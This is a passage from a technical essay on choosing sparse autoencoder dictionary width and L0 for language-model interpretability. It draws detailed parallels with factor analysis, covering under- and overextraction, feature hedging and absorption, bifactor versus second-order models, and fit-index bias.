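One proposal is to choose, among the SAEs that meet a fixed error tolerance, the one that describes activations in the fewest bits. A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same error, but identifying each one takes more bits. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the description takes 1,405 bits per token. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, so it shortens the description only if the wider dictionary needs at least three fewer active latents.

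Both extremes take more bits. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible 128-token text needs only one active latent, but identifying that latent takes about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, which does not follow from their formula but leads to the same conclusion. The criterion therefore rules out the one-latent-per-datapoint solution that an L1 penalty allows.

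They tested it on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the narrow ones had latents for small fragments of digits, and the very wide ones had latents that resembled whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description was in between and had latents for pen strokes that many digits share. The number of dead latents began to rise at about the same width, though they did not check this systematically. They also mention earlier experiments on artificial data in which the entropy of the latents bounced at the correct dictionary size. That is the closest thing to an elbow in this literature, but neither result comes from a language model.

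For Gemma 2 2B, the criterion would probably select a dictionary wider than 65,536 latents, because the description is still getting shorter at the largest width tested. To reach an error of 2.35, the widest TopK dictionary in the earlier table needs 20 active latents. These take 460 bits per token, counting 7 bits for each value and the bits that identify which latents are active. By interpolation, the 16,384-latent dictionary needs just under 30 active latents, or about 600 bits, and the smallest needs more than 40, or over 760 bits. Including the decoder would hardly change this. A decoder with 73,728 latents has 170 million numbers, which at 8 bits each add less than 3 bits per token over 500 million tokens.

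Ayonrinde and colleagues hoped that the criterion would also limit needless splitting. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". Using three always lowers L0, but its effect on description length depends on how often the features occur together. Counting only which latents fire, it lengthens the description from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per token if the features are independent, but shortens it to 0.69 bits if they occur together on 8% of tokens. The criterion therefore favors separate latents for combinations of closely related features, but not for combinations of unrelated ones.

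Description length is a poor safeguard against absorption. Suppose a parent feature is present on 25% of tokens and a child feature on 5%, always together with the parent. Encoding them with separate latents takes 0.81 + 0.29 = 1.10 bits per token. If the child latent absorbs the parent's direction, the parent latent fires on only 20% of tokens and the total falls to 1.01 bits. The dictionary with the gap in coverage therefore has the shorter description. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a hierarchical code, which mentions the child only when the parent is present, is shorter still (0.99 bits in this example), but an ordinary SAE does not use such a code.

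The criterion also requires training many SAEs and choosing an error tolerance. A stricter tolerance can change the selected width, so the result still depends on judgement, as it does with Dorrell's λ.

### Inferring the number from the data

Bayesian statisticians can avoid fixing the number of factors in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian sparse factor models with application to gene expression modeling* (2010) describes a factor analysis with a potentially infinite number of factors, only some of which are used to model the data. It uses a prior called the Indian buffet process, and there can be more factors than dimensions. But the sparsity is in the loadings, so each factor affects only some of the variables. An SAE instead assumes that few latents are active on a token, though each may affect every dimension of the activation.

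Someone could apply the same prior to a table of tokens and latents, but it builds in strong assumptions about the number of features. *Economic Complexity Unfolded* (2017), which uses the prior to study countries' exports, gives the expected total as the average number of features active per row times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of rows. For 500 million tokens, that sum is about 20.6. With an L0 of 160, the expected total is roughly 3,300 features, and doubling the data would add only about 110. The data can override the prior, but this total is far from the size of the dictionaries people train. *Economic Complexity Unfolded* also warns that the prior's assumptions may not suit data with many features or with rows that differ in sparsity.

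*SoftSAE* (2026) presents a newer SAE design that learns how many latents to activate for each input, with more for complex inputs and fewer for simple ones. This removes the need to fix L0, but someone still has to choose the width.

Another option would be to keep only the latents that reappear when someone retrains the SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers four designs at widths of 16,384 and 65,536, warns in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. For coverage, latents that are reproducible but incomplete would be a bigger problem. Absorption follows from the training objective, so an absorbed latent could reappear in every run and still miss the same cases.

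Nobody seems to have chosen an SAE's width with parallel analysis, MAP or any other psychometric rule, although a use in a paper's appendix would be easy to miss. The closest application to language models analyzes their test scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied parallel analysis to the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks and found five factors, or six after removing the effect of model size. Parallel analysis suits that problem well because there are far more models than tasks and the aim is to find fewer factors than tasks. The factors describe how models differ from one another in ability, so they do not indicate how many features any one model represents.

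## Is it worse to keep too few units or too many?

In factor analysis, keeping too few factors usually does more damage than keeping too many. The same seems to hold for SAEs when the concept is rare and specific, because such a concept needs its own latent. For a general concept, a wider dictionary can make things worse, because new latents may activate in place of the general one in some cases.

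### Too few or too many factors

In the earlier example of six variables in two blocks, the right model has two factors, and each variable loads at about 0.71 on its own block's factor. If the analyst keeps only one factor, the best fit gives all six variables a loading of 0.51 and predicts a correlation of 0.26 for every pair, instead of 0.5 within a block and 0.1 between blocks. All six loadings are wrong, and a student who is strong in one block and equally weak in the other comes out as average.

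Keeping three factors does much less harm. The first two already explain the correlations, so the third can only fit sampling noise. With 200 people, chance might add about 0.07 to the correlation between two variables from different blocks. A third factor that loads 0.26 on each of those variables would account for the extra 0.07, and the other loadings would hardly change. Many analysts ignore loadings below 0.3 or 0.4, so they would probably discard this factor.

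In *The Misspecification of Components and Factors*, a 1990 dissertation supervised by Wayne Velicer, Fava tested both errors by deliberately extracting too many or too few factors or principal components from simulated data. The loadings were 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, the samples had 75 to 450 people, and there were 4, 6 or 12 variables per factor. With loadings of 0.6 or 0.8, extracting even the largest number of surplus factors lost little information. Omitting a single factor lost a lot, each further omission lost more, and no condition consistently protected against this loss. Fava and Velicer later published this line of work as two papers, on overextraction in 1992 and on underextraction in 1996.

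Surplus factors do more damage when the real factors are weak. Two variables with loadings of 0.4 on the same factor correlate at only 0.16, and with 75 people, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.12. When the correlations are this close to the noise, a surplus factor can draw variables away from a real factor and split it, because the analyst rotates all the factors together. With loadings of 0.8, the correlation is 0.64, so noise of that size matters much less.

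The method also matters, because principal components have to account for all the variance, including what is specific to one variable. In the six-variable example, a third component can have loadings of 0.5 and −0.5 on two variables from the same block, even though only the block's factor connects them. In simulations by de Winter and Dodou, component loadings matched the true factor loadings less closely than common factor loadings did, both with too many units and with too few. Fava had found the two methods very similar after overextraction, so the evidence for that case is mixed.

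Wood, Tataryn and Gorsuch (1996), in *Effects of under- and overextraction on principal axis factor analysis*, examined both errors in principal axis analysis, a common way of fitting the factor model, with varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated. The usual advice for principal axis analysis is to extract too many factors rather than too few, and analysts follow it. *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the German WISC-V for Clinical Interpretability* analyses ten subtests of an intelligence test for children. It first extracts the five factors that the test's publisher proposes, then four, three and two, even though parallel analysis, the MAP test and the scree test all indicated two. *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups* also starts with five, although none of the statistical criteria suggested more than three in any age group.

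This approach is sensible for ten subtests, where the 50 loadings fit on one page and an analyst can quickly see which factors have no substantial loadings, but nobody can check 65,536 latents this way.

### Bloated specifics

Some surplus factors look real, such as what Raymond Cattell called a "bloated specific", a factor that appears because a questionnaire asks nearly the same thing several times. Suppose two of the six variables are rewordings of one question, so their correlation is 0.8 instead of 0.5. The block's factor explains 0.5 of that correlation, and a new factor with a loading of 0.55 on each of the two variables explains the remaining 0.3. Most analysts would keep a factor with loadings that high, and because the correlation is real, a larger sample would only make the factor clearer. But the factor measures little beyond the wording of one question.

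Repetitive questions can produce a bloated specific, a narrow factor that is unhelpful to a psychologist who wants broad traits. Someone who works with a dictionary may need narrow latents, as long as they represent something useful. But repetitive training text could have the same effect as repetitive questions, and produce latents for boilerplate before latents for a rare hazard.

### One latent for two features

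When a dictionary has no latent for a feature, part of that feature's direction can end up in another feature's latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this with an SAE that has a single latent. The data contained two features with perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when active. In one version, the parent feature was active on 25% of tokens and the child feature on 5%, always together with the parent. The latent mostly learned the parent's direction, but it mixed in about a quarter as much of the child's. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging.

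The reconstruction error explains the mixture. Let the latent's direction be *p* cos θ + *c* sin θ, where *p* and *c* are the directions of the parent and the child. Without a sparsity penalty or a constant vector, the average squared length that the latent reconstructs is

0.20 cos²θ + 0.05(cos θ + sin θ)²

because 20% of tokens have the parent alone and 5% have both. This is largest when tan 2θ = 0.5, or at an angle of about 13 degrees, where the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's. A latent that points exactly at the parent leaves an average squared error of 0.05. The tilted latent leaves 0.038, so training prefers the mixture.

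The tilted direction is also the first principal component of these data, calculated without subtracting the mean. A narrow SAE therefore makes much the same compromise as a factor analysis with too few factors. The size of the compromise depends on how common the child is. If the child appears with the parent in a fraction *q* of cases, the best angle θ from the parent's direction satisfies tan 2θ = 2*q*/(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.75, the child's component is 85% as large as the parent's. At *q* = 0.001, it is about 0.1% as large, and almost all of the child's direction ends up in the reconstruction error.

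A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the child never occurs without the parent and so never makes the latent fire on additional tokens. It can help when two features are merely correlated. When the child occurred in 20% of cases with the other feature and 10% of cases without it, Chanin and colleagues saw mixing with a weak penalty and none with a strong one. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent picked up a negative component of the child, whatever the penalty. An SAE with two latents learned both pairs correctly.

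With a strict hierarchy, a second latent instead leads to absorption, where the parent latent stops firing on tokens that the child latent handles. The two errors can be compared on the same data:

| | One latent (hedging) | Two latents (absorption) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the parent by its main latent | 100% | 80% |
| Coverage of the child by its best latent | 100% | 100% |
| Precision of that latent for the child | 20% | 100% |
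| Decoder direction of the main latent | Parent plus some of the child | Parent only |

The second latent makes the child much easier to find but the parent harder to cover. The comparison with factor analysis begins to fail here, because a surplus factor usually has little effect on strong factors, whereas the second latent changes when the first one fires. Since the data contain two features, absorption can occur even when the number of latents is exactly right.

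Hedging also harms interventions. The single latent has perfect coverage of both concepts, but ablating it on a token with both features leaves about 72% of the child's direction in place. On a token with only the parent, the same ablation subtracts some of the child's direction even though the child was absent.

### Hedging in language models

In language models, Chanin and colleagues had to look for hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training the original SAE on the same additional tokens without adding latents. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents now represent, their decoder directions should have shifted along the new latents' directions. The hedging degree measures this shift, minus the shift along 64 random directions. It uses only the decoder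 because absorption affects when a parent latent fires but not its decoder direction.

In tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionary widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree fell as the dictionaries got wider but never reached zero. It was far higher at 4,096 latents and below. Part of the fall may come from the measure itself. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50%, but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%, and the measure averages over all the old latents, most of which may be unrelated to the new ones.

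In one example of what the measure picks up, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent fired on links to style sheets in web page code, often the same few lines of boilerplate. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an attribute used to link style sheets and other files. It apparently covered this general kind of link, and its direction had absorbed some of the most common special case, style sheet links.

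A rare concept's chance of getting a latent depends largely on how often the concept occurs. Under a rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 65,536 live latents has an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 65,000 tokens. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would need a dictionary about 15 times as large for the same chance. The rule is based on one model and on concepts such as cities and chemical elements, so it is only a rough guide for a concept like deception.

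For a rare and specific concept, then, a dictionary that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide. The concept has no latent of its own and related latents contain only a trace of it, so intervening on latents cannot affect the rest.

### Four features for every latent

*SynthSAEBench* tests narrow dictionaries on a much larger scale. Its main data set has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features are correlated, 10,884 of them belong to hierarchies, and about 34 are active at a time. Every SAE in the benchmark has 4,096 latents, on the assumption that dictionaries for real language models are also too narrow.

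The best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, with each latent treated as a detector of the feature its direction matches best. Linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged an F1 of 0.974, with 98% precision and 97% recall, so the activations contained almost everything needed to detect those features. Nonlinear representations cannot explain the gap, because the features were linear by construction.

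The F1 score also excludes features that have no latent, which matter most when the concern is missing concepts. Even if every latent matches a different feature, 12,288 features are left out. Even the rarest of these are common compared with a safety-relevant concept, occurring about once in 2,000 activations, or roughly 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples. They were left out because the dictionary had too few latents, even though training included plenty of examples.

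As correlations between features got stronger, most SAEs explained more variance, but their F1 scores fell slightly. This is the effect expected from hedging, though it was small. When features share directions, an SAE with too few latents can reconstruct the activation more easily, but it is harder to tell which feature each latent represents.

*SynthSAEBench* cannot show that too few latents are worse than too many, because it keeps the width fixed. Absorption, hedging and the choice of L0 can all contribute to the gap between 0.88 and 0.974. The closest equivalent to Fava's simulations would be to train dictionaries with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 latents on the same data and measure the coverage of common and rare features separately.

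### Width and L0 change together

Such an experiment would have to account for L0, because a bad L0 can produce the same symptoms as a bad width. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used five features, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They then initialized another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and four of its latents acquired a component of the fifth feature, positive or negative depending on how the features correlated. The SAE had enough latents to represent every feature, but it couldn't use enough of them at once.

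With 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an L0 of 5 damaged every latent. An L0 of 18 also led to mixing, but many latents stayed correct. So having too few active latents was worse than having too many, much as with factors. At an L0 of 5, the damaged dictionary still had a lower squared reconstruction error (2.73) than a dictionary with the correct directions (4.88).

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and varied only L0. Sparse probes worked best at an L0 of around 200, while most of the open SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100. But 200 is not the right value for every purpose, since the earlier work on first letters found the best balance of precision and recall for single latents at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw signs that one L0 can be too low for some latents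 and too high for others in the same dictionary.

They did not vary the width, but their five-feature example suggests why widths are difficult to compare. A dictionary with latents for only three of those features should have an L0 of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, while one with latents for all five should have an L0 of 2. If both have an L0 of 1.2, the wider one is too sparse and will mix features. If both have an L0 of 2, the narrower one is not sparse enough. An experimenter who holds L0 fixed could therefore think the width caused damage that came from L0.

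Holding the sparsity penalty fixed does not solve this either. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* uses the same sparsity settings at every width, so that differences in results can be attributed mainly to dictionary size. But the same penalty can produce a different L0 at a different width, as it did in Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, the L0 of the ReLU dictionaries rises from 44 at 4,096 latents to 59 at 65,536.

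A fairer comparison would train dictionaries at several values of L0 for each width, choose the best one for the concept in question, and then compare the widths. L0 also affects which errors a dictionary makes. Raising it on *SynthSAEBench* increased recall and lowered precision, so two dictionaries with the same F1 can differ greatly in recall.

Chanin and colleagues found that L0 had only a minor effect on hedging compared with width, which seems to contradict the argument above. However, their measure detects how old latents change when new ones are added. If too low an L0 causes the mixing, adding latents may not reduce it, and the hedging degree could stay low even in a badly mixed dictionary.

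### Going wide and grouping the fragments

One response is to train a wide dictionary and group the latents that each capture part of a concept. Someone then only has to select all the latents in the group, whereas recovering a missing latent requires more training. Psychologists who extract five factors and then simplify rely on a similar argument.

Grouping works well for visible splits, such as the three base64 latents or the two for the letter L. It also works for absorption when the hierarchy is known. In the example with one parent and one child, selecting both latents restores coverage of the parent to 100% with no false alarms.

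The fragments are hard to find when their labels are unrelated to the concept, as with the "short" latent and the letter S. A similarity cutoff low enough to include that latent would probably also include many that belong to other concepts.

Labelled examples can reveal such fragments, but only the ones that occur in the sample. If a fragment accounts for 0.1% of a concept's occurrences, a sample of 1,000 independent examples of the concept has a 37% chance of missing it. A wider dictionary can have more of these small fragments, so the extra width that gives rare concepts their own latents also makes it harder to find all the latents for a general concept.

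Each new latent can also lower the group's precision. A latent improves the group's F1 only if the share of true occurrences among the tokens it adds exceeds half the current F1. In the explosives example, latents A and B together have an F1 of 0.91, so at least 46% of the tokens the next latent adds would have to concern explosives. The fertiliser latent adds 103 tokens, of which 10 (about 10%) concern explosives. An intervention that has to catch every case must still include that latent, despite the false alarms.

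Grouping also can't undo hedging, because the other features mixed into each latent's direction remain in the group. Extra width does not guarantee a latent for the concept, since new latents may go to features that already have many.

Some fragments don't reduce a monitor's precision, but ablating them still does damage. The "short" latent fires on a word that starts with S, so adding it to a monitor for that letter causes no false alarms. Ablating it removes the information that the word is "short" along with the information about its first letter. To suppress the letter everywhere, an intervention might have to ablate the latent for every common word that starts with S.

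## What do models of general and specific factors say about a concept in fragments?

An intervention can suppress a word's first letter without suppressing the word itself only if it separates what the fragments of the first-letter concept share from what is specific to each. Psychologists have worked on a similar problem since at least the 1930s. People who do well on verbal tests also tend to do well on numerical and spatial ones, and psychologists want to know how much of each score comes from a general ability and how much from a narrower one.

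### Second-order, Schmid–Leiman and bifactor models

Take nine test items in three groups (verbal, numerical and spatial), and standardize each item to a variance of one. In the second-order model, each item depends on a factor for its group, and each group factor depends on a general factor *g*. For item *j* in group *k*,

*x*ⱼ = λⱼ*f*ₖ + εⱼ

*f*ₖ = γₖ*g* + δₖ

All factors have a variance of one, so δₖ, the part of the group factor that *g* does not explain, has a variance of 1 − γₖ². The general factor affects an item only through the item's group factor.

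In 1957, Schmid and Leiman showed how to rewrite this model so that every item depends on *g* directly. Substituting the second equation into the first and rescaling δₖ to a specific factor *s*ₖ with a variance of one gives

*x*ⱼ = λⱼγₖ*g* + λⱼ√(1 − γₖ²)*s*ₖ + εⱼ

This Schmid–Leiman transformation leaves the predicted correlations unchanged and splits each item's loading into a general and a specific part. The ratio of the general part to the specific part is γₖ/√(1 − γₖ²), which does not depend on λⱼ and so is the same for every item in a group. Psychometricians call this the proportionality constraint.

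The bifactor model, which Holzinger and Swineford introduced in 1937, has no such constraint:

*x*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ*g* + *b*ⱼ*s*ₖ + εⱼ

In the bifactor model, every item has its own general loading *a*ⱼ and its own specific loading *b*ⱼ, and the factors are usually uncorrelated. The second-order model is the special case in which the ratio *a*ⱼ/*b*ⱼ is constant within each group. For nine items in three groups, the bifactor model has 27 free parameters and the second-order model has 21.

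If every item has a general loading of 0.6 and a specific loading of 0.4, the ratio of general to specific loading is 1.5 for every item, so a second-order model with λ = 0.72 and γ = 0.83 fits too. But if the three verbal items had general loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 and specific loadings of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, their ratios would be 3.5, 1.5 and 0.67, and no second-order model could reproduce the correlations exactly.

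Many analysts also use the Schmid–Leiman transformation to look for a general factor when they don't know the structure in advance. They extract correlated group factors, factor the correlations among them, and then apply the transformation. Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025), in *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement*, call this method flawed because it imposes the proportionality constraint, which the data may violate. They cite an example by Jennrich and Bentler (2011) in which the method fails to recover a bifactor structure.

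The number of factors does not show whether there is a general one. In the example with loadings of 0.6 and 0.4, items correlate at 0.52 within a group and 0.36 between groups. The correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 4.2, two of 0.96 and six of 0.48, so Kaiser's rule keeps one factor. With enough people, NEST should keep three. Three factors reproduce the correlations exactly if each pair of factors correlates at 0.69. The bifactor model reproduces the same correlations with four factors. Its general factor adds no dimension, because the column of general loadings is 1.5 times the sum of the three specific columns.

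### Omega and explained common variance

Psychologists often use the sum of the item scores to measure the general ability. In the example, this sum has a variance of 37.8. The general factor contributes (9 × 0.6)² = 29.16, the three specific factors contribute 3 × (3 × 0.4)² = 4.32, and the items' unique parts contribute 9 × 0.48 = 4.32.

| Index | Calculation | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
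| Omega-hierarchical | 29.16 / 37.8 | 0.77 | Share of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor |
| Omega-total | 33.48 / 37.8 | 0.89 | Share that comes from all the factors together |
| Explained common variance | 0.36 / 0.52 | 0.69 | General factor's share of the item variance that the factors explain |

Omega-hierarchical describes a score, so it depends on how many items the score includes. With 30 items in ten groups and the same loadings, it rises to 0.92, because the specific parts tend to cancel in a longer total. Explained common variance describes the loadings, so it stays at 0.69. *Searching for G*, a study of a reasoning test, recommends considering both when judging whether a test comes close enough to measuring one thing. It adds a third index, the percentage of uncontaminated correlations, which is the share of item pairs that have only the general factor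 in common. In the nine-item example, that is 27 of 36 pairs, or 75%.

A similar share could be computed for a dictionary as the fraction of a parent feature's total strength that the parent latent carries. In the four-feature model with full absorption, this share would be 80% across all tokens but zero on tokens with the child feature. The share would therefore be useful for interventions only if computed separately for each known subtype of the concept.

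### Simple structure and the sparsity penalty

Analysts usually rotate factors towards simple structure, in which each item loads on as few factors as possible. One common criterion multiplies an item's squared loadings on two factors, then adds up these products over all items and all pairs of factors. A lower total means a simpler structure. The bifactor loadings in the example score 9 × 0.36 × 0.16, or about 0.52. Three correlated group factors score 0, because each item loads 0.72 on its own factor and zero on the others. A rotation that minimizes this criterion therefore spreads the general factor over the group factors, leaving their correlation of 0.69 as the only evidence of it.

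A sparsity penalty has much the same effect on a parent feature. Here, tokens correspond to items and latents to factors. Simple structure requires few nonzero loadings per item, much as sparsity requires few active latents per token. After absorption, the specific latents contain the general concept, just as the verbal, numerical and spatial factors contain general ability.

A measure of interpretability can introduce the same preference. Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, propose an index that is the geometric mean of two quantities. One is the share of the items' total variance that the factors explain. (They also call this "explained common variance", but it is 0.52 in the example, not 0.69.) The other is the sparseness of the loadings, weighted by how much each factor explains.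 With their recommended settings, the bifactor loadings have a sparseness of 0.17 and an index of 0.30, while the correlated group factors have a sparseness of 0.57 and an index of 0.54, although both explain the data equally well. An analyst who wants factors that are easy to label could reasonably accept that ranking, but one who wants to find the general ability should not.

Jennrich and Bentler's exploratory bifactor rotation deals with the problem by rewarding simple structure in every column of the loading table except the first, which holds the general factor. No item in the example loads on two specific factors, so the bifactor loadings now also score 0, and breaking up the general factor no longer improves the score. However, the method can give different answers from different starting values, and it can merge a group factor into the general one. Matryoshka SAEs, which train a small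 dictionary inside a larger one, are designed for a similar purpose.

The proportionality constraint also has a counterpart in SAEs. If the parent's strength is always the same multiple of the child's, the two features always add up to the same direction, and a single latent can reconstruct both perfectly. If the ratio varies from token to token, one latent direction is not enough. This fits the partial absorption Chanin and colleagues found when they let the parent's strength vary. In factor analysis, too, items with different ratios of general to specific loadings distinguish a bifactor structure from a second-order one.

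### Why latents are not bifactor factors

In a standard bifactor model, the general and specific factors are uncorrelated, so a person can score high on the specific verbal factor and low on the general factor. But a child feature is active only when its parent is. If the parent is active on 25% of tokens and the child on 5%, their correlation is about 0.40. A bifactor model also allows an item to load on two factors, whereas Dorrell showed that an optimal sparse dictionary cannot keep separate latents for a strictly nested pair.

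Complete splitting also makes the general part harder to recover. After a rotation to simple structure, an analyst can still find *g* in the correlations among the group factors, as in the second-order model. The correlations among completely split latents don't reveal the general part. Suppose five latents for dog breeds each fire on 5% of tokens and never fire together. The correlation between any two is then about −0.05, and a factor analysis of their values would find no general "dog" factor.

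When "dog" splits into breed latents, the part they share remains in their decoder directions. If each breed latent points equally along "dog" and along a direction of its own, and all these directions are perpendicular, any two breed latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A second-order analysis of the decoder directions could then find "dog" again. Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE does something close to this by breaking decoder directions into parts.

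Real fragments may have much less in common than this. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for words starting with S. Two latents like that, with nothing else in common, would have a similarity of 0.12², or about 0.014. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity about 0.02 above or below zero, so comparing pairs of latents would not reveal the relation. Averaging a thousand such latents would give a direction with a similarity of about 0.97 to the probe, but only if someone already knew which thousand to average.

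### Does a good fit show that there is a general factor?

Bifactor models of intelligence beat second-order models in more than 90% of direct comparisons, but critics argue that the comparison is unfair. According to *Modeling General and Specific Abilities*, a study of an intelligence test battery, Murray and Johnson (2013) used logic and simulations to argue that fit statistics are biased towards the bifactor model. Its extra loadings can account for some of the minor, unintended correlations in real data, so it can fit better even if the second-order model describes the main structure correctly.

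Any constrained model should fit worse when the data violate its constraint. *On the Distortion of Model Fit in Comparing the Bifactor Model* (2016) makes this point about an earlier simulation, in which the second-order model's misfit grew with the size of the violation. That pattern does not show a special problem with bifactor models. *Why do bi-factor models outperform higher-order g factor models?* (2024) lists three explanations for the bifactor model's better fit. The model may be close to the truth, the fit statistics may be biased, or the abilities may form a network of mutual influences without any general factor.

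The same doubts apply to research on mental disorders, where many psychologists use a bifactor model to argue that a general "p factor" underlies all of them. *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* simulated data from correlated factors with small misspecifications, and common fit statistics mostly failed to identify the model that had generated the data. Clustered samples, such as patients who share doctors, can also mislead, because differences between clusters can look like a general factor in a single-level factor analysis. Strauss and Preacher point to many studies that used this kind of analysis on clustered samples and found a bifactor structure.

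Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, tested how flexible models are by fitting them to 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 variables. If a model fits many random matrices well, its good fit to real data is weaker evidence for it. They compared three bifactor models, which had three, four and five specific factors. Each model has 48 free parameters, because each of the 16 items has one general loading, one specific loading and one unique variance, regardless of the number of specific factors.

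| Specific factors | Within-group correlations (of 120) | Random matrices fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 | 41.7% |
| 4 | 24 | 35.0% |
| 5 | 18 | 29.6% |

With fewer specific factors, each group is larger, so the specific factors can adjust more of the correlations. AIC and BIC measure complexity only by counting parameters, so they would penalise all three models equally. An analyst who uses them to choose the number of specific factors could therefore favour a model with few of them just because it is more flexible. However, the threshold for counting a model as fitted was lenient. It corresponds to an RMSEA of at least 0.2, far worse than anyone would accept for real data. Bonifay and colleagues chose it to rank the models, and the ranking did not depend on the exact value.

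An exploratory two-factor model fitted 43.5% of the matrices, and a bifactor model with the same number of parameters fitted 31.4%. Surprisingly, 6.8% of the matrices met the threshold only with the bifactor model, which researchers usually treat as a test of a specific theory.

Bader and Moshagen (2022), however, fitted factor models to three million random matrices and found that the number of free parameters explained most of the differences in flexibility. They concluded that RMSEA therefore allows a fair comparison between bifactor models and their usual competitors. Bonifay and colleagues object that the models in that study had different numbers of parameters, so it could not isolate the effect of how the parameters are arranged. They also object that the study used only positive correlations and dropped every matrix on which any model failed to converge. In the second of its two simulations,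 the convergence rule excluded about a third of the matrices with nine items and 78% of those with 30.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mental tests almost always correlate positively, so the restricted set is arguably more relevant to intelligence research. Bonifay and colleagues show that the arrangement of parameters matters across all possible correlations, but not how much it matters for the data psychologists usually have. They also found that one bifactor variant was about as flexible as a model with five correlated factors and the same number of parameters.

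Testing how well a model predicts data it has not seen is a more direct check. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted six structures to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on six benchmarks. They measured how well each structure predicted held-out answers using the AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher predicted score than a wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

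| Structure | RMSEA | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Independent benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Second-order | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The bifactor model with correlated specific factors had the best RMSEA but predicted new answers much worse than the ordinary bifactor model. Hardy and colleagues also assigned items to benchmarks at random and refitted each model to see how much of its advantage came from flexibility. The ordinary bifactor model did well on both measures in the table. But its AUC is weak evidence for a general factor, because a model with six independent factors and no general factor predicted equally well.

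Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder baselines serve the same purpose for SAEs as random correlation matrices or shuffled items do for factor models. *Recommendations for adjudicating among alternative structural models of psychopathology* (2023) argues that psychologists should look beyond fit statistics, and compares models by how reliably they measure their factors.

### General factors that change their meaning

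Even when a bifactor model fits, its factors may make little sense. *Multi-Faceted Constructs in Abnormal Psychology* (Eid, 2020) describes applications in which a specific factor vanishes, has a negative variance or has an irregular pattern of loadings. Burns and colleagues reviewed 22 bifactor studies of attention-deficit and oppositional symptoms in children and found results so inconsistent that the general factor had no clear meaning.

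Eid attributes this mainly to groups that are not interchangeable. A general factor is easiest to define when the groups are like random draws from a large set of similar groups, so that another draw would give much the same factor. Inattention, hyperactivity and defiance are not interchangeable, so replacing one changes what the general factor represents. Subtypes of deception probably aren't either, so a "deception" direction computed by averaging latents for scams, flattery and false alibis could differ from one based on other subtypes.

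A more basic problem appears when researchers ask whether the general or the specific factors predict something else, such as school grades. Eid, Krumm and colleagues (2018), in *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*, prove that the question can have no answer. If all loadings equal one, an item is *Y* = *G* + *S*ₖ + *E*, and its covariance with a grade *C* is

Cov(*Y*, *C*) = Cov(*G*, *C*) + Cov(*S*ₖ, *C*)

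The data determine the sum of the general and specific factors' relations to an outcome, but not how to divide it between them. Eid and colleagues show this with test scores and grades from 219 students. When they assumed that the specific factors had no relation to grades, the general factor correlated 0.57 with mathematics grades. When they assumed that the general factor had no relation to grades, the three specific factors correlated 0.45 to 0.57 with them. Both models fitted very well. Letting the general loadings vary made the division possible in principle, but the estimates were so imprecise that no factor was significantly related to grades unless the researchers again fixed some relations at zero.

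The same algebra applies to a parent feature that always occurs with one of five children. The activations fix only the five sums of parent and child, *p* + *c*ₖ, and the sparsity penalty determines how the latents divide them. An inactive parent latent is therefore no evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

Eid recommends fixing the meaning of the general factor in advance. In a bifactor S−1 model, one group of items has no specific factor, so those items define the general factor. If they measure hyperactivity, a child's specific score for inattention shows whether the child is more or less inattentive than others with the same level of hyperactivity. Researchers can also measure the general factor directly, by including items about symptoms in general alongside items about symptoms at home, at school and during sports. If neither option makes sense, Eid advises keeping the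 correlated group factors without a general factor.

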